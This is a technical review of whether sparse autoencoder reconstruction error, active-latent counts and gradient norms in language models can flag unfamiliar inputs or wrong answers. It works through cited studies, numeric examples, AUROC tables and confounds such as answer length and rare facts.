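$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are fixed offsets. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the hidden state has entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. With so many directions, a network could copy almost any vector, so training must also keep most latents at zero.

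One way to do this is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes, to the squared error:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. But the penalty grows with a latent's size, so it also shrinks latents that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error alone. They list as a limitation that every token gets the same number of latents. A third design, JumpReLU, sets a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

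An SAE's design affects what its error measures. When a hidden state takes unusually many directions to represent, a JumpReLU SAE can activate more latents. A TopK SAE activates the same number on every token, so the excess directions end up in the error, and the number of active latents can't serve as an uncertainty signal.

### A worked reconstruction

Suppose hidden states have three entries, and the dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). With no offsets and an ideal encoder, the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state (3, 2, 1) as (3, 2, 0). The residual is (0, 0, 1), and the squared error is 1. The dictionary has no direction for the third entry, so no choice of latents could reduce this error.

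The same hidden state can leave a residual even if the dictionary also contains (0, 0, 1). A TopK SAE with $k=2$ keeps the latents with values 3 and 2 and drops the one with value 1, which leaves the same residual as before. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda=1$, it is optimal to shrink every latent by 0.5, so the reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the squared error is 0.75. In both cases the dictionary could represent the hidden state perfectly, and the error comes from the limit on the number of active latents or the penalty on their size.

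Researchers usually report an SAE's quality as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the average squared error with the spread of the hidden states around their mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If we add a second token with the hidden state (3, 0, 0), which the two-direction dictionary reproduces exactly, the average squared error becomes 0.5. The mean hidden state is (3, 1, 0.5), and both tokens lie at a squared distance of 1.25 from it, so the FVU is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. The first coordinate doesn't affect the variance because it is 3 for both tokens.

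A different kind of measure replaces the language model's original hidden state with the reconstruction and records how much the model's prediction loss rises. The result can look very good or rather poor depending on the comparison. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, with their largest SAE inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the same SAE scores 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means replacing the hidden state with zeros. Zeros damage the model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction would score well on this scale.

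### When one direction dominates

A low FVU can also mislead, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Language models produce a few enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which SAEs reproduce almost perfectly. If that direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE leaves 30% of the rest unexplained, the FVU is only 0.3%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

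Among SAEs that other groups have released, the problem ranges from severe to negligible. For Qwen Scope, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall FVU. The ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of hidden states with extreme lengths, which Qwen Scope's developers had also excluded from training. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two widely used collections, the two FVUs differed by 5% or less.

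An uncertainty signal requires a number for each token, not an average. The obvious choices are the squared error and the relative error, which is the squared error divided by the hidden state's squared length. The relative error has the advantage of staying the same when a hidden state and its residual both double. But a massive activation alone could make a token look almost perfectly reconstructed. If the hidden state (3, 2, 1) also had a component of length 100 in a fourth direction that the SAE reproduced exactly, the residual would still be (0, 0, 1), but the relative error would fall from 7% to 0.01%.

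### The case for error as a warning

An SAE has a limited number of directions, and training favours the ones that reduce error most often. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This suggests that when a language model does something unusual, the SAE is likely to lack the directions involved, and its error should rise. If models also make more mistakes in unusual situations, a high error would indicate that a mistake is more likely.

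The argument needs both steps, and either can fail. The language model may competently use a direction that is rare in the SAE's training text. For example, it could represent an obscure protein accurately in a direction the SAE never learned, and answer correctly. It could also repeat a popular myth with low reconstruction error, because the hidden states are probably ordinary ones that the SAE reproduces well. Low error is weaker evidence than it seems, since the artificial data shows that an SAE can rebuild most of a vector from the wrong directions.

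### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024; journal version 2025) is the most detailed analysis of how much of the error comes from missing directions. Engels and colleagues passed about 247,000 hidden states from general text through public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to predict the errors from the hidden states by linear regression. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so the dominant-direction problem should hardly affect the results.

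A linear rule can predict some kinds of error but not others. If the dictionary lacks (0, 0, 1), the residual is always the third entry of the hidden state, which a linear rule can copy. If the dictionary is complete but $k=2$, the residual is whichever entry is smallest, and no linear rule can reproduce that. For example, (3, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), but (1, 2, 3) leaves (1, 0, 0).

Engels and colleagues found that regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Their abstract gives these as about half and over 90%. The figure for the vector is an average over its entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this differs from the share of total variance, because entries that hardly vary count as much as entries that vary a lot.

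A linear rule can predict the squared length of an SAE's error more easily than the error vector itself. The proposed explanation is that the errors consist mostly of directions the SAE hasn't learned, which are rarely active and nearly at right angles to one another. The squared length is then roughly a sum of separate contributions, one from each active direction, and a linear rule can approximate each of them. In the simplest case, where an entry is always 0 or 2, its square is always twice the entry. A linear probe fitted to an SAE's errors can therefore estimate most of the variation in squared error on new hidden states without running the SAE again.

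Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the vector linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held roughly fixed, wider SAEs had less total error, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size, so the reduction must have come from the linear part. They attribute the linear error that disappeared to absent features, which are directions that a small dictionary lacks and a larger one learns. When they extrapolated the trend to much wider SAEs, some linear error remained. They suggest that this error is dense structure that a small number of directions can't capture.

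This gives three components, but the boundaries between them are uncertain. The estimate of leftover linear error depends on extrapolating beyond any SAE they measured, and in other layers the nonlinear error shrank somewhat as the SAE got wider. They suspect that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE itself introduces. To test this, they made artificial hidden states from an SAE's own reconstructions and added noise either to those states or to the SAE's output. The estimated nonlinear error tracked the noise in the output, with a correlation of 0.90. But a similar test on sums of random vectors didn't work as expected.

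Another of their experiments tested whether those mistakes come from the encoder choosing the wrong latents. If they did, a slower and more careful search through the same dictionary should reduce the nonlinear error. The search cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's choices are probably not the main cause. The remaining explanations are inaccurate directions in the dictionary, or structure in the hidden states that doesn't fit the SAE's assumptions.

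The argument for using reconstruction error as a warning applies only to the part of the error caused by features missing from the SAE. The length of the whole error vector combines that part with all other sources of error. The part due to missing features is also the part that shrinks as SAEs improve, so improving an SAE could make its error less useful as a warning.

### Which tokens have large errors?

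Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do. Engels and colleagues predicted each token's squared error under a larger SAE by multiplying its squared error under a smaller one by a single constant. The predictions were good for every pair of widths they tried at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, though less accurate for widths further apart. This is encouraging for an uncertainty signal because it means the error reflects more than the chance effects of one training run. But the SAEs all came from Gemma Scope, and similar training could make them fail on similar tokens.

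They also tried to predict the size of the error in Gemma 2 9B from simpler quantities: the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the hidden state and the language model's loss on that token. Each predicted it much less well than the full hidden state did, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did best.

Loss was not a good predictor of reconstruction error, which is some evidence that the error doesn't mainly measure the model's uncertainty. If it did, it should be high where the model predicts badly. But loss is a noisy proxy for uncertainty because it also depends on which token actually comes next. The entropy of the model's prediction would have been a better comparison.

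The make-up of the error also depends on the text used to train the SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. Compared with Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, these SAEs left a smaller error, a larger share of it was nonlinear, and its length was harder to predict. The paper's proposed explanation is that a specialised SAE has room for medical directions that a general one leaves out. The results support the idea that much of the linear error is learnable. They also mean that the size and make-up of the error depend on the SAE as well as the language model.

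### Does a larger error do more damage?

The length of an error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, but not how much the difference affects the model's predictions. An experiment on GPT-2 small in March 2024 replaced hidden states with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap also varied considerably between tokens, with many reconstructions having no more effect than random points and some having far more.

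SAE errors therefore looked unusually harmful, as if SAEs systematically lost the information the model needed most. Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the measurement in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* but revised the interpretation. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a purely random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim moved each hidden state along the difference between two unrelated hidden states. The effect was generally much closer to that of the SAE error, and nearly the same at layer 6.

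SAE errors thus seem to do about as much harm as other realistic changes of the same size, while random noise is unusually harmless. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears under the fairer comparison. This slightly overstates the result, because Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable differences between layers that they couldn't explain.

Even with their revision, an error's length doesn't reliably show how much it affects the model's predictions. Two changes of equal length can differ several-fold in effect, depending on their direction. The effect also isn't proportional to length. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors step by step, the predictions barely moved at first and then shifted steadily. They also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its hidden states. These SAEs typically have large reconstruction errors that do little harm to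 the predictions.

The length of the reconstruction error is more informative on average. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths with the same number of active latents, and found a close relationship between squared error and the damage to GPT-2's and GPT-4's predictions. Engels and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear error each raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. But an uncertainty signal has to rank individual tokens, and averages over many tokens can hide the differences between them.

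### What the residual is used for

Researchers have since studied how the model uses the part that SAEs miss. When they trace a computation through SAE latents, such as how a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, they keep the residual as a separate "error node" so that the reconstruction and the error still add up to the original activation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Marks and colleagues found that removing these nodes from the main stack of hidden states severely disrupted the model's performance on the task. Ameisen and colleagues, using a related kind of dictionary on an 18-layer model, found that 39% of the influence from input to output passed through error nodes.

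The model therefore uses part of the residual. A large residual may even contain the computation that produces a correct answer, so there is no general reason to treat it as a sign of failure.

A reconstruction with a small error can also lose important information. The reconstructions (3, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 1) are equally far from the original vector (3, 2, 1). If the third entry records whether a city is a capital, only (2, 2, 1) preserves that fact. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that SAEs with the same squared error and the same number of active latents can differ in this way, each preserving information that the other distorts.

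Deshpande tested how much room this leaves in practice by training pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair had an extra loss term that penalised any change in what a linear readout (a weighted sum fitted to predict some target) could recover from the hidden states. Over three pairs, the extra term reduced readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing squared error. About two-thirds of randomly chosen targets became clearly easier to recover, but nearly a tenth became clearly harder.

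The new SAEs gave better readouts but didn't always preserve GPT-2's behaviour better. When Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into the model, the new SAEs disturbed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than the standard ones did. But on prompts where the model had to choose which of two names completes a sentence, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with the standard ones, even though the new SAEs' reconstruction error was no larger.

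## Does reconstruction error flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Most of the published evidence on reconstruction error concerns unfamiliar inputs, not wrong answers. Unfamiliar inputs are also the more natural first test, because the case for using reconstruction error as a warning starts from unusual text. The fullest study is *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026). They expect an SAE to reconstruct an unfamiliar input badly, to need unusually many latents to represent it, or both, so they combine the reconstruction error and the number of latents into one score.

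### The energy score

For a hidden state $h$ with reconstruction $\hat h$, the energy score is

$$E(h) = \frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which that latent is active. The error term is 2 when the error is twice the median. The other term adds up the strengths of the active latents, with more weight on rare ones. With natural logarithms, a latent active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6 and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. A latent active on 90% has a weight of −2.2, so very common latents lower the score.

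Suresh and colleagues introduce the latent term as a measure of how many latents are active, but it also depends on their strength. One latent with a weight of 4.6 and a strength of 3 adds 13.8, the same as three latents with that weight and a strength of 1 each. Both terms also tend to grow with the length of the hidden state, and *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that a standard SAE reconstructs the longest hidden states very badly.

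### Typos in simple stories

Text that is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet is hard to find, so Suresh and colleagues trained their own small, 25-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the text splits into tokens. The researchers then added typos to a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitalisation.

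Adding more typos to a story activated more latents. With a typo in every word, a story activated nearly 30% more latents at layer 6 than the clean version. This figure counts the different latents that became active anywhere in the story, so it measures variety across the whole text. A clean story with a richer vocabulary would presumably activate more latents too.

The energy score, averaged over each story, also rose, from a mean of 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words. Style had a similar effect, with a mean of 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The distributions barely changed when the researchers retrained the SAE from different random starting points, so the score doesn't seem to be specific to one training run.

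When 80% of the words had typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the average clean score accepted 97.7% of clean stories and flagged 99.8% of stories with typos, for an overall accuracy of 98.8%. When 20% of the words had typos, the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped heavily. The table compares energy with two older signals, the entropy of the model's predictions and Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state is from the average hidden state in training, adjusted for how much hidden states normally vary in each direction. AUROC here is the chance that a story with typos scores higher than a clean one.

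| Score | AUROC, 20% typos | AUROC, 80% typos | Correlation with energy, 20% | Correlation with energy, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

Energy did best at both levels, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance, which needs no SAE, was modest.

Suresh and colleagues cite the near-zero correlations at 20% typos as evidence that energy gives distinct information about unfamiliarity. The correlations do imply that energy isn't just entropy in another form, since with mild typos it is almost unrelated to how unsure the model is. But whatever is unique to energy may not be useful. Stories differ in subject and style, and each score could respond to different irrelevant features of them. A classifier given all three scores would show whether energy adds anything to the other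 two. The higher correlations at 80% are less surprising, since all three scores respond when the text changes a lot.

Another experiment tested whether energy can rank stories that all contain typos. The researchers sorted such stories into ten groups by energy, fine-tuned a copy of the small model on each group, and measured how well it then predicted other stories with typos. With typos in 80% of the words, training on high-energy groups gave a final loss up to 3.2% lower than training on the lowest group. The largest reduction was 1.9% when sorting by Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% when sorting by entropy. Extra training should help most where the model lacks knowledge, so this result modestly supports a link between energy and epistemic uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that high-energy stories contained stranger typos and gave the model more practice.

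The effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Its mean energy rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of the words, but the two distributions overlapped more than they did for the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much broader training data, which probably included many typos.

### Error or latents?

None of these results shows how much the reconstruction error contributes. Suresh and colleagues report that it rises with typos and on Shakespeare and poetry, but they don't give detection results for either term of the energy score alone.

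If their formula is taken literally, nearly all the energy comes from the latents. The error term is 1 for a median training token, while the average energy on clean stories is 527.9. For error alone to explain the rise from 527.9 to 568.7, the average error would have to grow by about 41 times the median. But the formula may not match the actual calculation. The small model's hidden states have 512 entries. If the researchers averaged over the entries to get $s$ but summed over them in the numerator, a typical token would score about 512 on error alone, and the error would dominate. Llama's figures don't fit this reading well, because its hidden states have 4,096 entries and its average energy is far below that.

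The latent count carries some information by itself. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, found that the average count in GPT-2 small was 52.0 on English text, 60.0 on computer code and 78.9 on random tokens. In Google's Gemma-2B, the averages were 60.3, 64.3 and 78.3.

The average number of active latents differs little between kinds of text compared with the variation within each kind. If the counts are roughly bell-shaped, the published standard deviations imply an AUROC of about 0.62 for telling code from English in GPT-2, and about 0.56 in Gemma. Gemma's low figure may be reasonable if its training data included plenty of code. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also suggest an alarm that goes off at 500 active latents, because random tokens occasionally activated thousands in Gemma. But the counts on random tokens average 78.3,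 so at most 16% of them can reach 500, and the alarm would miss the rest.

Their experiment supports the claim that the count tends to rise on unfamiliar text. It doesn't show that the count is a reliable signal of epistemic uncertainty, as they describe it, because they didn't compare the count with wrong answers or with any direct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Other detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't use reconstruction error to score inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, trains SAEs to minimise the error but then scores images with the encoder alone. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) detects off-topic text in Gemma 2 by following which latents are active from one layer to the next. Successful detection with an SAE is therefore often no evidence that reconstruction error is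 a useful signal, although the error may still be informative.

### Certifying a stand-in for the model

Reconstruction gaps also appear in mathematical guarantees about how well an SAE can stand in for its model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, insert the reconstructions at one layer and call the patched model a proxy. Their guarantee is an upper limit on the original model's average loss:

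$$R(M) \le R(\text{proxy}) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R$ is the average loss on text from a given source, and $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average absolute difference between the two models' losses. The last term accounts for the proxy being restricted to latents that appeared in a separate sample of text. $\eta$ is the chance that an input needs other latents, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss.

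For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are about 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits per token, which add up to 7.17. Allowing for the fact that only 10,000 sequences were tested raises the limit to 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it beats uniform guessing over the vocabulary, which has a loss of 16.97 bits, so this one passes easily. A limit calculated directly from the model's own loss, without an SAE, is much tighter at 5.50 bits, so the limit calculated with the SAE is useful only for learning about the SAE.

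The loss difference and the check for latents outside the sample each have a value for every 32-token sequence. But the guarantee applies only to averages over a source of text, so it can't certify a single input. The loss difference also compares the model with its proxy, not with the truth. If both confidently name Lyon as the capital of France, the loss difference on that answer can be zero.

The difference also depends heavily on the layer. On the same kind of text, it averaged 10.4 bits at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B and 0.9 bits at layer 30. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers allowed 64 active latents per token in an SAE designed for 192.

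On very unfamiliar text, the loss difference can fall when it should rise. In the earlier paper by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, it fell from 0.50 bits on English to 0.14 on random tokens in Gemma-2B, and from 0.22 to 0.06 in GPT-2. They attribute this to the model and its proxy both defaulting to uniform predictions and therefore agreeing.

Their own figures suggest a different explanation. For Gemma, uniform guessing would give a loss of 17.97 bits per token, but the proxy's loss on random tokens was 18.78. To keep the loss finite, the researchers mix every prediction with a uniform one, which caps Gemma's loss at 18.97. The proxy was worse than uniform guessing and close to the cap, as it would be if it still gave most of its probability to sensible text. Two models that both give the actual tokens almost no probability will have nearly the same capped loss, even if their predictions are quite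 different. A small loss difference on such text is therefore not evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

Their certificate did reject random tokens. For Gemma, the limit was 27.2 bits on random tokens, compared with 13.6 on English. Of the 13.6 extra bits, 12.4 came from the proxy's higher loss and about 1.6 from latents outside the sample, while the reconstruction gap slightly reduced the total. Ordinary prediction loss would have flagged these inputs without a certificate.

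The later paper also used a milder test, replacing 15% of the tokens at random. The certificates for all three models remained informative in this test and failed only on fully random text. This is reasonable for a guarantee about averages, but too coarse for deciding which answers to withhold.

### From unfamiliar questions to wrong answers

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether typos make models less accurate, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They altered only the questions and left numerals unchanged. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and that of its reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. The number of active latents in Llama rose with the number of typos. The researchers report only the latents for this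 test, not the reconstruction error or the energy score. Adversarial prompts that bypassed Llama's safety training also tended to activate more latents than those that failed.

The MMLU result is a trend across averages, so it doesn't show that the questions with the most active latents are the ones Llama gets wrong. Suppose 100 clean questions activate 100 latents each and Llama gets 67 right, while 100 questions with typos activate 110 latents each and it gets 51 right. Accuracy falls as the count rises, as in the experiment. But every question in a group has the same count, so within either group the count can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

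Mixing the two groups raises the AUROC to only 0.58, even though the count detects typos perfectly in this example. The AUROC stays low because the model gets a third of the clean questions wrong and about half of the altered ones right. To exceed 0.58, the score would have to separate right from wrong answers among questions with the same share of typos, and Suresh and colleagues don't report whether it does.

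The accuracy drop may also have causes largely unrelated to extra latents. On MMLU-CF, a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training, typos in 75% of the words cut Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. That is about half the drop that typos in 5% of the words caused on the original questions. Llama may have memorised some of the original MMLU questions and been unable to recall them after even a single typo.

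A fine-tuning experiment comes closer to testing whether the unusual latents cause errors. The researchers took automatic transcripts of spoken passages, which contain misheard and misspelled words, and trained Llama to move its latents on them towards the average for clean text. Llama then answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%. But its score on the clean passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, although they had no distortion to correct. So most of the improvement probably came from something other than correcting distortion, such as adapting to this kind of passage.

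### Scoring single answers

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have scored individual answers by SAE reconstruction error alone and tested those scores against correctness. There is therefore no AUROC to compare with those for gradient norms, confidence or semantic entropy.

The closest study is by Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), who examined reasoning errors in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a block's output from its input. For each reasoning step, they traced how the active latents influenced one another and the output. They trained a classifier on a summary of the resulting graph, including the number of active latents, their strengths, the density of connections, and the output's probability and entropy.

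The classifier detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.76 on Boolean logic, 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.59, 0.76 and 0.63 for the best competing method on each task. These results are good, but they come from the whole set of features and can't be credited to reconstruction error. Despite the AUROC of 0.76 on Boolean logic, nearly all the steps the classifier flagged there would be correct, because only 0.2% of the steps were wrong and its average precision was about 1%.

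Other studies predict errors from the SAE's latents instead of its reconstruction error. *HalluSAE* (2026) does this for hallucinations. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) do it for multiple-choice questions, and they found that many predictive latents respond to the format of the prompt.

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) examines reconstruction error only as a control. Passing hidden states through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) without altering any latents changed neither the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the entropy of its answers. This suggests that the information the SAE failed to reconstruct had little influence on those answers overall. The error could still be larger on questions the model gets wrong, even if it doesn't cause the wrong answers.

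Suresh and colleagues' MMLU experiment could be extended to test directly whether reconstruction error or the latents identify wrong answers. They ran Llama on each question, know whether it answered correctly, and could compute the reconstruction error from the same hidden states. They could then calculate the AUROC separately at each level of typos, for the error alone and for the latents alone. Because they measure the hidden states before the model responds, such a score would predict whether Llama will fail on a question. Judging a particular answer would require measuring the error on that answer's tokens.

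## What else moves these signals, and how can it be ruled out?

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, of which 20 are wrong, and 100 long ones, of which 60 are wrong. A score based only on length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one gives 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs. The wrong answer is long and the right one short in 4,800 pairs, the wrong answer is short and the right one long in 800, and both have the same length score in the other 4,000. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 6,800 / 9,600, or about 0.71. Within either length group, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

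Answer length is a confound here because it affects both the score and the error rate. The score still has some use, since an operator who withheld the long answers would discard more wrong ones than right ones. But the operator could count words without a gradient or an SAE, and the count can't help anyone decide which long answers to trust.

### Length and gradients

Much of the evidence on gradients and length comes from research on selecting training data. *LESS* (2024), which describes a way to choose examples for fine-tuning, reports that longer examples tend to have smaller gradients and sketches a reason. Treat each token's gradient as a part $\mu$ shared by the whole text plus independent noise with an expected squared length of $v$. Averaging over $T$ tokens preserves the shared part and cancels much of the noise:

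$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{v}{T}$$

If $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is 1 and $v$ is 9, the expected squared norm is 2 for 9 tokens and 1.1 for 90. Summing the token gradients instead of averaging them multiplies these figures by $T^2$, which gives 162 and 8,910. So a longer answer has a smaller norm if the gradients are averaged and a much larger one if they are summed.

As texts get longer, measured gradient norms fall more slowly than they would if the gradients were pure noise. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a paper on choosing which model should teach another, found that the norm of the averaged gradient falls roughly as $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Going from 10 tokens to 100 would halve it, while independent noise alone would divide it by about three. The paper's explanation is that longer texts contain a larger share of unimportant tokens. Liew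 and colleagues give a similar reason why EPGS scores lower when it uses the whole answer instead of the key name. For Llama-2-7B, the score barely changed on TriviaQA, where answers are short, but fell on SQuAD, where the model often writes full sentences.

Whether length helps or hurts a gradient signal depends on which answers are longer. *LearnAlign* (2025), which selects data for reinforcement learning, also found smaller norms for longer responses and notes that incorrect responses may be longer. If they are, an averaged norm would tend to be low on wrong answers, where an uncertainty signal should be high. A summed norm would be high on them even if the model were no less sure. Grünefeld and colleagues average over tokens and don't control for length, so length may have hidden part of a real signal in their tests. SemGrad sums over tokens, so length could have improved its results.

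Kamat and colleagues left the gradient norm out of Grad Detect partly because length affects it, but length can also affect the gradient's direction. *DeGMatch* (2026), another paper on data selection, measured how closely each example's gradient aligned with the average gradient of its group. The average cosine similarity was −0.02 for instruction-tuning examples and 0.40 for short mathematical solutions. Among long reasoning texts, alignment rose with length before levelling off (rank correlation 0.65). The paper treats this as consistent with a length effect but not proof of one.

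A detector that compares an answer's gradient with an average "wrong" gradient could still respond to the answer's length, even if it discards the norm. Grad Detect mostly avoids this problem by using fixed replies in place of the model's own answer, although the length of the question can still vary.

### Rare words, confidence and difficulty

An unusual word can produce a large loss gradient even when the answer is correct. Suppose a model asked who directed a film nearly always writes "Christopher Nolan", but one sample includes his middle name, Edward, which had a probability of 0.05. The loss on that token and its gradient are both large, although the model gives little probability to any other director.

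EPGS may also flag rare facts, which are a harder case. Liew and colleagues argue that this caution is desirable where mistakes have serious consequences, but it can also withhold right answers. If 10 of 100 answers about common facts are wrong, and 50 of 100 about rare facts, a score based only on rarity gets an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting wrong answers. Withholding every answer about a rare fact would catch 50 of the 60 wrong answers but also discard 50 right ones.

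Rarity, unlike length, is connected to missing knowledge. A model has seen less text about obscure people, so a signal that tracks rarity may partly capture what an epistemic measure should. Whether to treat rarity as a confound depends on the claim. Rarity doesn't count against using a gradient as a general warning, but it does count against the claim that the gradient separates true rare facts from false ones.

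The most direct rival explanation is the model's confidence, since most gradient scores shrink when the model is nearly certain. Activation size can also affect these scores. Igoe and colleagues scored images by how concentrated the output probabilities were, then multiplied that score by the size of the features entering the last layer. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers from 0.94 to 0.995. For a classifier trained on the house numbers, it lowered the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.81 to 0.64. A gradient score that combines confidence with activation size can therefore do better than confidence alone on one dataset and worse on another, without containing any further information about uncertainty.

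The signal also depends on the layer. EPGS scored best with the last transformer block in 10 of 12 comparisons, so that block is a reasonable default. But Liew and colleagues compared layers on the same collections they used for their main results, so the reported scores may be slightly optimistic. A good score at one layer also isn't enough to identify what affected the gradient there.

One possible confounder is the difficulty of a question's subject, because gradients vary by subject. If a model is weak at chemistry and strong at geography, a score that separates chemistry questions from geography questions will predict errors across a mixed test, but it may not help identify which chemistry answers are wrong.

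### Moving to another model

A signal that really measured uncertainty should keep its direction from one model to the next, even if its scale changed. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic regression on the answers of three models and applying it to the fourth. They repeated the test after dividing each squared gradient norm by the squared length of the model's whole weight vector, to allow for differences in scale:

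| Held-out model | TriviaQA: norm | TriviaQA: rescaled | TruthfulQA: norm | TruthfulQA: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The averages are below 0.5, and rescaling didn't help. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that whether larger gradients go with correct or incorrect answers varies by model, and that anyone using the norm should calibrate it separately for each one.

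The practical advice is sound, but the test doesn't show that the link reverses within any model. Dividing all of one model's norms by the same number can't change their order, yet rescaling moved OLMo's score on TriviaQA from 0.45 to 0.55 and Llama 3.2's score on TruthfulQA from 0.53 to 0.47. The regression must have changed the direction it learned from the other three models, even though only their relative scales had changed.

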